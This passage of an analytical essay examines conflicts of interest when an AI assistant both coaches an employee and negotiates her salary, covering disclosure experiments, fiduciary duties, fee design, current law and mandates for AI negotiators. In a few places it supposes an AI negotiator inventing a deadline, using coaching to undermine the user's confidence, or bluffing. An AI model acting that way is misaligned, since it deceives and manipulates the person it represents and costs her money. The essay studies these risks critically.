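Disclosure led advisers to inflate their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by $2.67 more, which was not enough to offset the increase, and they earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and partly because having warned them made exaggeration feel more acceptable.

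Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow it. Refusing became awkward because it implied that the adviser was corrupt, or denied the adviser money they had openly said they wanted. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

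Other experiments are less discouraging. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that disclosure had little effect either way. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment did not have that choice, but a provider does because it sets its own fees. A disclosure rule might therefore work best by making some fees too embarrassing to charge.

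None of these experiments used an AI adviser. A model has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but it might still push users harder if its instructions said they had been warned. "Sponsored" labels had little effect on which books people chose when using a persuasive chatbot. An employee who likes her AI coach may also find distrusting it as awkward as distrusting a person.

The experiments suggest ways to improve disclosure. The provider could state the amount, such as "We earn $8,400 if you accept this offer and nothing if you don't", because users can't judge how large the bias might be from a general statement about fees. The notice could come from outside the conversation, and the user could have a day to withdraw an acceptance before the negotiator sends it. Regulators and journalists could also use published fees to look for bias, even if few users read them.

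### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

A duty of loyalty makes the provider, not the employee, responsible for dealing with the conflict of interest. Stanford HAI proposes such a duty for both the developer that trains a model and the company that turns it into a product, at least for agents that serve consumers. It considers the duty most important in areas such as finance and healthcare. It notes that these companies are not currently required to disclose their conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so.

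*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains why a software company might owe its users a duty of loyalty. The company must have control over a user's interests and must also have undertaken to act for the user. Control alone isn't enough, since an employer has it over an employee without being a fiduciary. Lange argues that a company can make this undertaking through design, because an assistant that appears attentive and concerned for the user invites reliance, regardless of the terms of service. The case for a duty is stronger when the assistant has a more sensitive purpose, encourages people to confide more, or is used for longer. By this test, a company would owe an employee a weaker duty for a salary negotiator she used once than for a coach she talked to for weeks, and combining the two would extend the coach's stronger duty to the negotiation.

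Lange also draws on a rule from fiduciary law that a company should eliminate a conflict of interest or, failing that, neutralise it, and should cease the activity if it can do neither. The salary example, in which the provider takes 10% of the first year's pay, shows how this could work.

To eliminate the conflict, a provider could charge a flat fee whether or not a deal closes. It would then earn the same fee whether the user accepts $84,000 or holds out for $95,000, though it would still save a little computing time if the negotiation ended early.

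Neutralising it means keeping a fee that depends on the result but stopping it from pulling the provider away from her interests. Suppose the provider took a share, s, of whatever she gets above her $80,000 minimum. If p is the chance that holding out succeeds, the provider gains from holding out when

15,000sp > 4,000s

which requires p to be above about 27%. That is the same threshold as hers, down from 88% under the 10% fee.

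This fee works less well in a combined assistant. If the coach persuaded her to record a minimum of $76,000, the provider's share of an $84,000 deal would double. The provider's threshold for holding out would also rise to 42% (8,000 ÷ 19,000), giving it a new reason to settle early. A fee that is neutral for the negotiator would therefore give the provider a reason to use the coaching to make her less confident. The provider would also earn much less. Even if it took half of the $4,000 above her true minimum, it would earn $2,000, compared with $8,400 under the original fee.

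If neither approach works, the provider should stop combining the roles. It might decline to negotiate for anyone it has coached, or offer only advice. Lange leaves conflicts between two users to later work, so this rule mainly covers conflicts between a user and the company.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a looser standard that lets a company disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to help. Companies could comply with it more easily, but they could also choose the remedy with the weakest evidence behind it. Erickson also considers the risk that a loyal assistant becomes overbearing, and would have it warn users about risky choices without usually preventing them. For example, the employee should be free to take $84,000 because she wants the argument to end.

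In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule close to Lange's. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest arising from their use of predictive software. Critics argued that the definition of such software could cover a spreadsheet, and that disclosure should often be enough. The commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

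### Whether a duty of loyalty changes what people get

Financial advice offers some direct evidence, because similar advisers in the US have worked under different duties. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared sales of annuities, retirement products sold by insurers, in states that did and did not hold brokers to a fiduciary duty. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

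In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang studied a federal rule meant to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers who advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, partly because insurers began to offer more low-expense ones. An appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

These results are more encouraging than those for disclosure. But a court can compare an annuity's fees and returns with those of other products, while a salary negotiation leaves no similar record of what the employee could have had. A duty of loyalty might therefore change how providers charge, which outsiders can check, more than how hard their negotiators bargain.

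The duty of loyalty also has drawbacks for users. A free assistant funded by commissions might have to start charging, and some companies might stop offering advice on anything important.

### Can a company be loyal to its users?

The best-known objection to imposing a duty of loyalty to users is that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen (2019) made this argument in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a response to legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data. If a platform makes money by exploiting what it knows about its users, they argued, its directors can't serve both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make platforms look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures, such as limiting their size or banning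 some business models.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. Shareholders can't demand that a company break safety rules for profit, and they couldn't demand that it breach a legal duty to users either. If the duty made some business models unviable, that would be part of its purpose.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Tuch argued that the objection rests on confusing the company's duties with those of its managers. As Yang and Nyarko summarise the reply, fiduciary law also routinely covers people with duties to more than one principal. A law firm, for example, has partners who want profits and clients to whom it owes loyalty. Yang and Nyarko add that the objection has less force against an intermediary like theirs, which helps two people with one transaction and doesn't make money from their information.

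The replies are convincing that the duty is legally possible, but less so that it would work. A law firm's clients pay its bills and can see much of what it does, while users of an assistant funded by advertisers or employers can't see as much and aren't the ones paying. Khan and Pozen's fear about the label also seems reasonable when a company can call its agent a fiduciary while collecting its fee from the other side. However, lawmakers can adopt both a duty of loyalty and structural rules, and a serious duty of loyalty might lead a provider to separate its roles.

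Desai and Riedl would rely partly on engineering. Agents usually reach other companies' systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests outside software can make. An API could reject any acceptance of a settlement that lacked the employee's approval. This would prevent unauthorised settlements, but not bad advice about whether to approve a settlement.

### What the law requires in December 2026

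Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people.

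A negotiator that invented a deadline to get the employee to accept $84,000 might meet the first conditions, but it isn't clear that losing $11,000 a year would count as significant harm. The same article bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Serious debt could qualify as such a vulnerability, though a fear of conflict probably would not.

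The Act also requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An employer's human resources manager would therefore learn that the negotiator is an AI, but the rule does not require the system to disclose whom it represents or who pays for it.

Older consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions, including hidden commercial intent, and specifically bans search results that conceal paid placement. Whether a chatbot's recommendation is a search result is debatable, but the general ban on misleading consumers applies either way. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar rules and lets the competition regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Neither law exempts a company that says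 its AI agent made the decision.

The US has no general federal duty of loyalty for AI assistants. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so a provider that promised independent advice and secretly sold its recommendations could violate it. A provider that made no such promise and disclosed its commissions would face much less legal risk. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, whether or not they use software. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies placed AI agents outside their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction.

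States have written rules for particular kinds of chatbot. California's and New York's laws on AI companions mainly deal with suicide risk and reminding people that they are talking to a machine. Utah prohibits mental health chatbots from using what someone says to choose which advertisements to show. From 1 January 2027, California businesses whose chatbots can't help a customer must try to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). New York City has proposed requiring companies to disclose customer service chatbots and offer a human instead, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

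New York State's financial regulator has begun to examine assistants that both advise and act. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reported on 7 December that the Department of Financial Services had issued a request the previous week for information from firms on the uses and risks of consumer AI agents, their data and training, the controls on their actions, and cybersecurity. The regulator also wants to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). The answers may shape later policy, but the request doesn't change what an assistant may do.

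### Rules that cover one role at a time

Most of these rules apply according to a product's purpose or recommendations. A combined assistant can move from a regulated task to an unregulated one in one conversation and keep what it has learned.

| What the assistant does | Closest rule | Why it may not help the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Hears about her panic attacks while coaching | Utah's limits on mental health chatbots | A career coach may not count as one |
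| Recommends asking for $95,000 | US investment advisers' fiduciary duty | A salary is not an investment |
| Bargains with her employer | The EU rule that people must know they are dealing with an AI | It protects the employer, and doesn't cover loyalty to her |
| Keeps her on hold as a customer | California's customer service rule | It covers a business's chatbot, not one that acts for her |

A provider could also describe its product in the way that attracts the fewest rules. It might advertise an assistant as a wellbeing tool but call it a general productivity tool in the terms of service. Broad definitions can reduce this problem, but they could also impose a therapist's obligations on chatbots that only make friendly small talk.

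European data protection law comes closest to regulating the movement of information between roles. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. If the employee told a coach the minimum she would accept, using that information in a negotiation might need a new justification. Health information has stronger protection, and using it often requires explicit consent. But a provider could define the original purpose as "helping with your career", which would plausibly cover coaching, advice and bargaining. A narrower purpose for each role would protect her more, but she would have to approve more requests.

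General agency law could close some of the remaining gaps because its duties arise from acting on someone's behalf, whatever the industry. No settled case law yet applies it to a provider whose assistant negotiates badly.

### How an AI negotiator should behave

AI companies have started asking lawyers what a good negotiator owes the client and the other side. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic has consulted law firms about this. The talks cover haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and negotiating better salary offers. Anthropic declined to comment, and the details come from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

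The company was considering having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also considering how often the agent should check with its user, and how to make it suspicious enough of other AI agents without making it "paranoid".

An employee could use a signed mandate to tell a combined assistant which facts from coaching it may release, such as the project that saved $200,000, and that her minimum is a limit and not a target. However, people might sign the mandate without reading it. If it authorised the agent to "settle on reasonable terms", it would protect the provider much more than the employee.

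Lawyers' rules suggest some of what the mandate should contain. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, so a lawyer would have to tell the employee about the $84,000 offer. The rules also forbid false statements of material fact to the other side, but under their official commentary, a statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one. An American lawyer can therefore often say "she won't take less than $95,000" even if the client would accept less.

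An AI system probably should not have a lawyer's freedom to bluff. A lawyer who bluffs an opponent can still be honest with a client, but Anthropic has found that training a model to be tougher in business may make it less honest in general. Declining to discuss the employee's minimum would protect her nearly as well as bluffing about it. It would also be easier for a provider to test, because any false statement would count as a failure.

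Rules of conduct may matter less than the quality of the agent. Colliander reports that 201 employees took part in Project Swap. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the others were told to try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference, in line with the results of Project Deal. If the same is true of pay, an employee would lose little by using a negotiator that also considers the other side's interests.

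Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. They suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they understand the people they represent. The employee could test her negotiator this way in a few minutes by ranking several possible offers and checking whether it ranks them the same way. If she preferred $84,000 with a day at home to $88,000 without one and the agent ranked them the other way around, it might have learned her salary target but not how much she values the day at home.
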